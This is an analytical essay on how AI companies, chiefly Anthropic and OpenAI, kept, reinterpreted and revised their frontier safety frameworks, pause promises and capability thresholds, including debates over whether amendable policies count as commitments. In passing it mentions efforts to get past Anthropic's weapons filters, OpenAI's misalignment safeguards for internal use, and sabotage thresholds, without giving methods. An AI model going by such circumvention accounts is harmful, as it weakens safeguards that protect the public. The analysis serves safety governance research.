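Critics also asked whether OpenAI had acted too late. In July, before OpenAI announced anything about Astra, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts thought the company might already have passed its own red lines. Constantin (2026) raised a similar doubt in August in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI said all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were High and not Critical. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and the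 company's leadership makes the final decision.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report was right, OpenAI reorganised the people responsible for its thresholds just before a model reached the highest one.

### What separates the smooth cases from the disputed ones

Thresholds based on ability carried over to later models. OpenAI accepted that a framework from April 2025 applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, and Anthropic applied a safety level from 2023 to a model two generations later. Neither company argued that its promise covered only the models it was selling at the time. The disputes were mostly about what the promises required once a model had triggered them.

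Anthropic had an easier time partly because it knew what it had to produce. Anyone can check whether a sabotage report has been published, and by May 2025 Anthropic had already developed the filters that ASL-3 required. OpenAI's misalignment safeguards, by contrast, applied to internal use that outsiders could not see, and its promise about Critical models depended on standards it had not yet written. A company that puts off deciding what a promise requires will have to decide while a valuable model is on hold.

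How difficult each commitment was to keep probably mattered too. Writing a report did not delay Opus 4.6, and the ASL-3 safeguards did not prevent the release of Opus 4, whereas a full halt could have set OpenAI back by months against its competitors. With only four cases from two companies, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic kept its promises more smoothly because they were clearer or because they were easier to keep. Because a pause is a greater sacrifice than a report, OpenAI's incomplete pause may be better evidence of a company's willingness to accept a setback than Anthropic's punctual report.

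Timing affected how much outsiders trusted each company's account. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the standard took effect, and OpenAI explained its reading of the misalignment requirement in the system card for the model in question. Both explanations may have been sincere, but critics had good reason to suspect that each company had changed or interpreted its requirement to allow a release it already wanted. OpenAI could have avoided much of this suspicion by clarifying its framework in November 2025, when it predicted that a model would soon cross the threshold but none of its models had yet done so.

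## How companies have revised their commitments

A company can often change a commitment it does not want to keep. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised or replaced their own frameworks. Some revisions made the policies stricter, while others removed a requirement shortly before the company released a model that might have had to meet it.

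### Four kinds of revision

The simplest revision is an unannounced edit to the text on a company's website. In a logged edit, the company publishes a new version with a changelog that lists what changed and often why. A company can also keep the wording but interpret it differently, as OpenAI arguably did when it explained which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed. Finally, it can replace the whole document, which leaves few sentences that readers can compare with the old ones.

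A quiet revision is a change that the company does not announce or does not describe as a change. A new reading of the existing text is usually quiet, because the company tends to say the words always had that meaning. A logged edit or a replacement can be partly quiet if the company leaves something out of the log or calls a substantial change minor.

Changelogs matter for successor models because people need to know which text was in force when a model came out and whether it had recently changed. A redline is better because it marks every insertion and deletion, so the company can't choose what to omit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions. It did not publish them for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which contain some of the largest reductions in what it promised. A redline of version 3.0 would have been nearly useless because Anthropic rewrote the whole policy,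 but that reason does not apply to version 2.1.

### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

The table lists the most important changes to Anthropic's policy and the time until a major model followed.

| Version | Before | After | Model that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Tests specified in advance | A reasoned case that the model is far from each threshold | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days |
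| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Define the next safety level's tests before developing models at the current level | Reconsider all thresholds when upgrading safeguards | Claude Opus 4, 52 days |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Protect weights from all but the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders | Exclude all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Claude Opus 4, 8 days |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Mythos Preview, 42 days |
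| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Ambiguous threshold for automated AI research | The stricter of two definitions | Mythos Preview, 5 days |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Ability to replace scarce experts on weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | Fable 5, less than 3 weeks |

In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped predefined tests because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. An early ability to replicate autonomously would also now lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. The post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the company's red lines had become "more implicit and ambiguous".

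On the same day, Anthropic disclosed four instances in which it had not followed the old policy to the letter. It had finished some evaluations three days late, replaced tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, used weak methods to draw out some abilities, and not designed one set of tests to establish a required safety margin. It changed the policy's wording in response to three of the four. The changes may have been sensible, since Anthropic had learned that some of its rules were impractical, but they meant that more flexible rules applied to later models.

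Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed a promise about future models. Anthropic had said that by the time it developed models at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next, so that it would not build a model it did not yet know how to assess. Anthropic explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is reasonable, because a model can be very good at biology and much weaker at AI research. The policy still promises to reconsider thresholds, but this is vaguer than a promise to define tests, and it applies only when Anthropic upgrades its safeguards.

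It is unclear whether Anthropic logged this change at the time. The notice on its policy page described "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the old one. The changelog attached to version 2.2, six weeks later, records the decision, but this does not prove that the entry was there on 31 March, because Anthropic has hosted more than one file of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). A copy of the policy page at Longterm Wiki, a reference site, links to a different file from the one stored in early April 2025.

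Anthropic logged the change in version 2.2, which narrowed the security standard just before Opus 4. It called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote", but the footnote determined which employees the standard had to stop from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of stealing the weights, and that the main danger from weapons-related abilities came from large numbers of people getting around a model's filters. That is a serious argument, but a single thief could publish the model, giving large numbers of people access to it without any filters.

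### The removal of the pause

Version 2.2 set a rule for a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic had them ready. Anthropic could use temporary measures that were equally protective. If it had none, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. It would also not train any model that was equally or more capable: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

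Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so by 2026 the promise mattered mainly for the next level, which the company had never fully defined. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards for future models became recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

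Anthropic gave several reasons for revising its policy. Its tests could no longer show that some risks were low, but could not show that they were high either, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had moved towards promoting growth and competitiveness. Some safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had described as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have set easy requirements for the levels it had not yet defined, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

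Anthropic's current policy keeps a narrower duty to delay. The table compares how version 2.2 and the current policy apply when Anthropic is about to finish a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and its safeguards are inadequate.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay while it believes it has a significant lead |
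| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches their overall level of protection |
| A rival has such a model but weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its own requirements | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic does not know how good its rivals' safeguards are | Pause | Use its best judgement |

The third row shows that the old promise already had an escape clause. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection and this created a serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary, points out that Anthropic could also always revise the policy. The rewrite still made a large difference, because Anthropic no longer needs a reason to continue and has a duty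 to stop only in particular circumstances.

### What else changed in version 3.0

In its current policy, Anthropic kept its minimum of ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological weapons. It also kept the annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures, the channels for staff to report violations, and the requirement that the board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company.

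The main additions were the periodic risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic must get an outside review of any report that covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers would need to assess the risk. Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", but its log of them, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, is unusually good and preserves the wording of former goals. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build a system that could find ways around Anthropic's filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic met it in October, almost three months early, and removed it from the roadmap two weeks later.

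The changelog for version 3.0 itself is much less useful. It contains only a sentence calling the update a comprehensive rewrite and a link to the announcement, which covers the main changes but leaves out several that appear when one compares the texts:

- The old weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new ones cover only chemical and biological weapons.
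- The old policy listed cyber operations as an ability that needed continuing assessment and might need stronger safeguards. The new table of thresholds has no entry for it.
- Anthropic removed the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed it.

The last change is less drastic than it looks, because a new threshold for sabotage covers much of the same danger and the risk reports address it. Anthropic also handles some legal requirements in a separate compliance framework. The omission of cyber operations is harder to understand. Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at cyberattacks, the model's most conspicuous danger and one for which the policy had no threshold. Under the old entry, Anthropic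 had promised only to assess the danger and consider restricting access. It did restrict access, but without a rule that would require it to do so for the next such model.

All three changes fit the definition of a quiet revision, although Anthropic left the old version online. Two smaller changes also fit. The current policy no longer contains the promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than the basic safeguards. Anthropic also used to promise to publish changes before they took effect, but now it can publish them on the same day.

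### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic repeatedly redefined its threshold for automated AI research as its models approached it. Version 2.2 set the upper threshold at two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold was growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year.

Version 3.0 kept the idea of compressing two years of progress into one, but some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that AI's overall capabilities had to improve twice as fast. If AI doubles what each researcher gets done but experiments still have to wait for computing power, progress might speed up by only 40%. That would meet the threshold as those readers understood it but fall well short of the one in version 3.1.

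Anthropic described this change in two slightly different ways. On its policy page, it said that neither of two updates significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog, it called the changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

Anthropic raised the threshold again in version 3.4, in July 2026. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help. If the average had been 35-fold a year but the fastest sustained period had reached 50-fold, the threshold would rise from about 1,200-fold to 2,500-fold. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If AI only kept progress steady while other sources of improvement ran out, that would not meet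 the threshold, however much slower progress would have been without AI. Anthropic made the change because it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define.

The timing could have been very convenient for Anthropic. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Despite the stricter definition, Anthropic declared the threshold met in November based on its expectations, so it is hard to argue that the change was meant to avoid ever reaching it.

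Anthropic disclosed that decision in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and version 3.4 was still in force. The changelog did not record the decision, though it was one of the most important events in the policy's history.

New promises can also appear outside the policy. At the end of November, Amodei announced several voluntary steps that Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time". Under one of them, which he called an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed this as hopelessly inadequate. The promise's wording covers later models, but as long as it exists only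 in an essay, the policy's rules on board approval and changelogs do not apply to it.

### OpenAI's 2025 framework

OpenAI replaced the December 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it released o3 and o4-mini. The first version tracked four dangers, including persuasion, and barred OpenAI from deploying any model still rated High in one of them after safeguards were applied. The new version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address through its rules for model behaviour, investigations of misuse and limits on political campaigning.

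OpenAI explained the change by saying that the framework should focus on dangers that met certain criteria, such as being measurable and capable of causing severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because its effects are gradual and hard to measure. Under the revised framework, no level of persuasiveness would stop OpenAI from releasing a later model. There is no good evidence that OpenAI made the change so that it could release o3, since it had rated its earlier models only Medium for persuasion.

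OpenAI also added an escape clause that makes its commitments for future models depend partly on what other companies do. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

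OpenAI announced both of these changes but was less open about a third. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company no longer generally required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models, and that it had left this out of its list of changes. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and someone with bad intentions could use it to bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether testing fine-tuned versions was necessary, but he wanted OpenAI to be clear that it had backed away from a commitment. Anthropic's version 3.0 was also a well-publicised revision that contained a quieter one.

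### Google DeepMind and Meta

In Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025 it replaced these intervals with an intention to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. It also warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google published this version on the same day it deleted its pledge not to build weapons, and a day before it made Gemini 2.0 Pro available as an experimental model.

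The sixfold rule was only an aim, so Google did not withdraw a firm promise when it changed the wording to "regularly". But outsiders could have asked whether Google was keeping to the earlier schedule, and the new wording gives them much less to check.

Google's September 2025 revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier, so the two companies apparently disagreed about whether a framework for severe risks should cover this danger. Google's next revision, in April 2026, gave the company more room to decide when an improved model needs a fresh assessment.

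Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, two months before Llama 4. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and in it Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the critical level of risk until it could reduce that risk. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it tested the model under a replacement, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which extended the earlier one by also addressing the danger of losing control of a model. But the new name makes it less obvious to readers that they should compare the two documents, and a company that replaces its framework at launch gives outsiders no time to examine the rules before it applies them.

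### How outsiders follow the changes

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, the broadest recent comparison, seven reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators. The index found that four companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. In December 2025, METR had counted only eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, so four would be a large share, although the two organisations did not examine exactly the same companies.

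The institute is not neutral on this subject. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 it campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. It also chose the indicators. These are reasons to be careful with the grades, which require judgement, but they cast less doubt on the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. However, the phrase "weakened or dropped" covers quite different cases. Anthropic replaced a general duty to pause with narrower duties to delay, which is a much bigger change than adding an exception.

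An index appears at most a few times a year, so it can miss edits that a company makes and reverses between editions. The Midas Project's tracker is designed to find these by monitoring companies' policy pages and recording any changes. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed a reference to its White House commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would make this clearer.

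Without the tracker's comparison, Anthropic might never have had to explain that edit. A tracker's main weakness is that comparing texts can't show whether a company has abandoned a promise or only tidied a page. It also can't detect when a company reinterprets wording it hasn't changed, and it is of little help when a company replaces a whole document, because nearly every line is different. It will miss promises in places it doesn't monitor, such as an essay or a prospectus. A tracker would have shown that Anthropic deleted its promise about the next safety level, but someone would still have had to notice that the deletion mattered.

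### Whether revisions cluster before launches

The timing of several of these revisions looks suspicious. Anthropic made three of its first five within eight days of announcing a model, and OpenAI and Google each made one the day before a release.

Three of the five Anthropic revisions came in the eight days before a launch. The probability of this happening by chance can be estimated roughly. Anthropic launched a model about every nine weeks, or 63 days, on average between September 2023 and April 2026. At that rate, a revision on a randomly chosen day has about a 13% chance (8/63) of falling in the eight days before a launch, and the probability that at least three of five would do so is a little under 2%. If Mythos Preview does not count as a launch, because the public could not use it, only two of the five fall within the eight days, and the probability of at least two is about 12%.

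There is some evidence that revisions cluster around launches, but it is weak. It depends heavily on one model, and the eight-day limit was fitted to the dates after the fact. Many launches also had no revision nearby. Anthropic left its policy unchanged from May 2025 to February 2026 while it released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, four months after its last revision.

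Even if policy revisions cluster strongly around model launches, that would not prove that companies weaken rules in order to release models. Preparing a launch forces a company to apply its policy, and in doing so it discovers ambiguities and impractical requirements. Companies may also prefer to publish everything at once. However, measuring from launch dates can understate the problem, because a company may start using a model internally long before the public hears of it. A revision published six weeks before a launch could come after the company has learned what the model can do.

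A better test of a revision is whether the next model would have had trouble meeting the old rule. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week after version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards, so the new policy probably made little difference to its release. The exclusion of some insider threats from the ASL-3 security standard is the most troubling case, because Opus 4 was the first model that had to meet that standard. Anthropic has not published enough about its security at the time for outsiders to tell whether it could have met the old version.

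## Whether a promise that can be changed at will is a promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and people argued about whether it had broken a commitment or only updated a policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. "That's not how commitments work," he wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy.

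Habryka was replying to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Someone had earlier complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger explained that he had been describing the text and had not ruled out changes to it. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never pass on private messages. A week later, it changes its privacy policy, as a clause in the policy allows, and sends the messages to strangers. The website described its policy accurately, but the user wanted to know what would happen to the messages.

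### The argument and its premises

Habryka's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A commitment limits what the person who makes it may later choose.
2. A policy that its author can amend at any time sets no such limit.
3. So such a policy commits its author to nothing.

The word "limit" can mean two things here. A strict limit makes an option impossible, but few promises do that, since someone who promises to repay a loan can still keep the money. A looser limit makes an option wrong or gives it bad consequences for whoever chooses it. The first premise is plausible only in the looser sense, and in that sense the second premise is not always true, because amending a policy can also have bad consequences for the company.

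A promise differs from an amendable policy in who can end the obligation. Only the lender can cancel a borrower's debt, but a company can release itself from its own policy by amending it.

How much this matters depends on how the company can make the change. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that fails a certain biology test, and its newest model fails.

If the company can amend the rule the day before launch, the promise doesn't have to delay the release. Only embarrassment might stop the company from amending it, so the second premise is close to true.

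If a company must give 90 days' notice before changing its promise, it has to hold back a failing model for about as long as Anthropic has usually taken to release the next Opus model. That puts a real limit on the failing model, though not on the one after it. The company could also weaken the limit by giving notice during training, as soon as it expects the model to fail.

If changing a promise requires an outsider's consent, the second premise doesn't apply, because the company can't make the change alone. The strength of the promise then depends on whether the outsider is independent and willing to refuse. Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a change, but that requirement doesn't give the Trust a veto.

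Karnofsky objected that "we can revise anytime" was not remotely accurate. He had started pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year of effort. But Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Opus 4. Rewriting the whole policy was evidently much harder than editing a footnote, and outsiders couldn't know in advance how hard either would be. The second premise is too strong as a general claim, but it is close to true for small changes made just before a launch, and those changes can matter a great deal.

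Habryka said that Anthropic never made a commitment, but he also accused it of breaking a promise. These claims are consistent if the promise was in what Anthropic's staff said about the policy. He reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. Even if a policy that its author can amend is not a promise, telling people that they can hold the company to it is much closer to one.

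### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and always thought of the first one as a "v1" to improve on. He argued that nobody can reliably predict which safeguards will matter most in a few years, so a rigid rule may make a company work on the wrong ones. He worries, for example, that concentrating on the theft of model weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security. He also said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. Other companies could draw the same lesson and promise less from the start.

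He also argued that the policy could be useful without being unbreakable. He had hoped it would make companies work urgently on safeguards and give lawmakers tested practices to build on. A voluntary pause was not one of his core goals. His best evidence is that, largely because of the policy, Anthropic's researchers prioritised filters that block requests for help with weapons. When staff later proposed changes to the safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the changes in its next public report.

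This is a good counterexample to the second premise, because a rule that Anthropic could have rewritten still changed what its staff did. Habryka doubted that the filters had achieved much and guessed that about ten hours of effort would get past them. One commenter who had tested them reported that a method for extracting biological information took around 40 hours of work, and that a fix followed.

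Second, Karnofsky expects Anthropic to find honest reporting easier without the threat of a pause. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of them, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

The commenter aysja drew the opposite lesson. If the prospect of a pause can distort Anthropic's judgement, aysja argued, people should doubt its ability to govern itself, and removing the pause leaves it free to release very unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since psychological pressure can also distort judgement. Anthropic could have kept the pause and reduced the problem by letting an outside body decide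 whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Karnofsky's third argument is that a pause by one company might not reduce risk. He believes some rivals close behind Anthropic would see it as an opportunity. It might not persuade governments to act either, since even a well-funded randomised trial had not shown whether the risk of Anthropic's models helping with weapons was high or low. He thinks a company that paused in this "grey zone" would look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but is not confident that he could define those circumstances well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

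Another commenter compared the promise to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a nuclear attack may do no good, but a credible threat to retaliate can prevent the attack. Similarly, a credible promise to pause might have helped prevent a race, even if pausing makes little sense once the race is under way. One weakness of the comparison is that retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause by Anthropic would help a rival that only wants to get ahead. The promise could still have influenced rivals that wanted to slow down and needed assurance that Anthropic would too.

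### The three options that GovAI compared

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, in their assessment for GovAI, set out three options for Anthropic:

- It could keep the promise and pause when its safeguards were inadequate. It would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came. That would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.
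- It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

They preferred the third option because they thought being honest about constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. Their first reaction to the rewrite had been rather negative, and they still believed it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted heavy criticism. They did not expect the same reaction to a risk report that admitted the risk was too high but justified the release anyway. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they felt less of a loss than some other critics did.

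Karnofsky had considered something like the second option, leaving the old policy in place until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans. He also feared that if Anthropic used the clause, other companies would learn that they could scrap a promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

The third option does seem the best of the three, but Anthropic had other choices. GovAI's assessment suggests firm promises that would be much less burdensome than a pause, such as minimum spending on safety goals, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability level. The comparison also starts from a promise Anthropic had already made, so it can't show that making the promise was reasonable. Habryka agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, but he thinks the company should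 never have published it and should answer for having done so.

### How the escape clause widened

Karnofsky's defence relies partly on the fact that Anthropic's policy always allowed for exceptions, but the exception in the first version was very narrow. In September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help defend against it. The first version also contained a sentence, which aysja quoted, rejecting the idea that catastrophic risks from other companies' models made such risks acceptable in Anthropic's own.

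METR proposed a somewhat looser exception that year for any company adopting such a policy. A company could continue if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Under the second version of its policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had weaker protection at the same threshold, a much more ordinary situation than the emergency the first version required. If a well-known competitor had released a poorly filtered model that could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic could have lowered its own safeguards, though the first version would probably have required it to keep them, because a careless competitor is not a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

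In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the old exception applied only if a rival reached the threshold first or was about to, but that under the current version Anthropic is willing to get there first.

The promise was therefore fairly firm as written in 2023, but from October 2024 it depended much more on rivals. This history supports Habryka's second premise, since a narrow escape clause offers little protection if the company can replace it with a wider one. But it also suggests that Anthropic took the text seriously, because a company that felt free to ignore its policy would have had little reason to write an escape clause, let alone revise it.

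### What people did because of the promise

A company can wrong people who act on its policy even if the policy is not strictly a promise. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that he always renews the lease, then watches her turn down another flat. He may be free to change his mind, but because he led her to rely on him, he owes her a warning before she gives up the other flat, and perhaps compensation if he stays silent.

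Aysja made this argument against Anthropic, writing that many people had relied on the promise to pause and had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen. He wanted to know who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it.

In the wider discussion, Habryka recalled Anthropic employees saying at several events that the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. He also described people who thought it important for American companies to beat China. When he objected that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. If his account is right, the promise affected how they viewed the race.

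thezvi also reproduces an exchange between the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic. Ó hÉigeartaigh believed that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas expected that the first had happened, though he thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example. He accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment and regretted any part he had in that, but thought that talk of not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. He disputed the last point, because he understood the voluntary policy as a way to make regulation more likely by showing that its rules worked.

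Thomas's answer about recruitment is the strongest evidence of reliance, because he works for the company and the answer doesn't help it. But none of these accounts identifies anyone who took a job they would have turned down without the promise to pause, so it is hard to say how much people lost.

The evidence about legislation is weaker. Lawmakers built on frameworks like Anthropic's, but this does not show that they would have written stricter laws if Anthropic had never promised to pause.

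Anthropic's best defence is that its policy openly allowed for amendments, so nobody should have treated it as permanent. This defence works well against people who only read the policy, but less well against those whom Anthropic's staff told to treat it as binding. Karnofsky himself accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

The timing also weakens this defence. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025, more than a year before the public heard about it. A researcher who joined in the autumn of 2025 because of the promise to pause could not have known that her future colleagues were already discussing its removal. Anthropic should have warned her that the promise might change, even though it didn't owe her a permanent policy.

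Habryka wants Anthropic to avoid the problem in future by saying it "intends" to do something, and thezvi agrees. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy" instead. Thomas's phrase is probably more accurate, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks while they are in force. The phrase also makes clear that the commitment lasts only as long as the policy does.

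### Why a sincere promise can fail later

A company can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it a few years later. Economists call this time inconsistency, where the plan that looks best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. A promise to pause is especially vulnerable because the company gains trust when it makes the promise but bears most of the burden much later.

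A simple model illustrates the problem. Suppose a company keeps its promise as long as

*C* ≤ *R* + *pF*,

where *C* is the cost of keeping the promise for the current generation of models, *R* is the damage to the company's reputation if it breaks the promise, *p* is the chance of a legal penalty and *F* is the size of that penalty. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars. Reputational damage is 60 and the penalty is 200, so breaking the promise costs 80 if the chance of a penalty is 10%, and 160 if it is 50%.

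| Generation | Cost of keeping the promise | 10% chance of a penalty (breaking costs 80) | 50% chance of a penalty (breaking costs 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 2 | 40 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 3 | 120 | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| 4 | 300 | Breaks it | Breaks it |

Stronger enforcement makes the promise last one generation longer. Even if the penalty were certain, breaking the promise would cost the company only 260, which is not enough to make it keep the promise in the fourth generation. Outsiders also learn little about the third generation from good behaviour in the first two, because keeping the promise has not yet cost the company enough to test it.

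Now suppose the promise is worth 500 to the company in trust, provided people believe it will last for all four generations. Keeping it throughout costs 470, so the company would be better off making and keeping the promise than making none. But by the third generation, the company already has most of the benefit and compares only 120 with 80. People who foresee this won't believe the promise, so the company won't gain the trust it hoped for. It would therefore be better off if it could prevent itself from changing its mind.

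In this model, the company considers one generation at a time. If it looked ahead and expected to break the promise in the third generation, it would have less reason to keep it in the first two. This was part of Karnofsky's case for acting quickly. He did not want Anthropic to keep carrying the daily burden of a policy that he thought it should not follow in the end. Revising a policy early and openly may also harm a company's reputation less than breaking it on launch day.

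Commitments can realistically become harder to keep as models advance. Anthropic reported that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not remain true at higher levels. Karnofsky thought that protecting models against state-backed attackers within about two years would require a pause, potentially for years, or restrictions with a similar effect. A company that is already behind in the race also has more to fear from a delay. Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found evidence of this effect in a simplified race.

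The model leaves out the possibility that a company keeps its word because it thinks it should. Anthropic kept its two restrictions on military use even though it lost the Defense Department as a customer by doing so. thezvi concludes from that dispute that a company taking a particular stand now offers more hope than its promise to take one later.

### Promises backed by sanctions

Game theory offers some evidence on how voluntary promises could work better. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled two developers racing over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. The more often the winner has skipped precautions, the more likely a disaster is to wipe out its gains.

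Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If a developer that always skips them has between about a 33% and a 78% chance of disaster, competition pushes both developers to take risks, even though both would be better off being careful. When the chance is lower, the benefits of speed outweigh the danger even for the group, and when it is higher, each developer has enough reason of its own to be careful.

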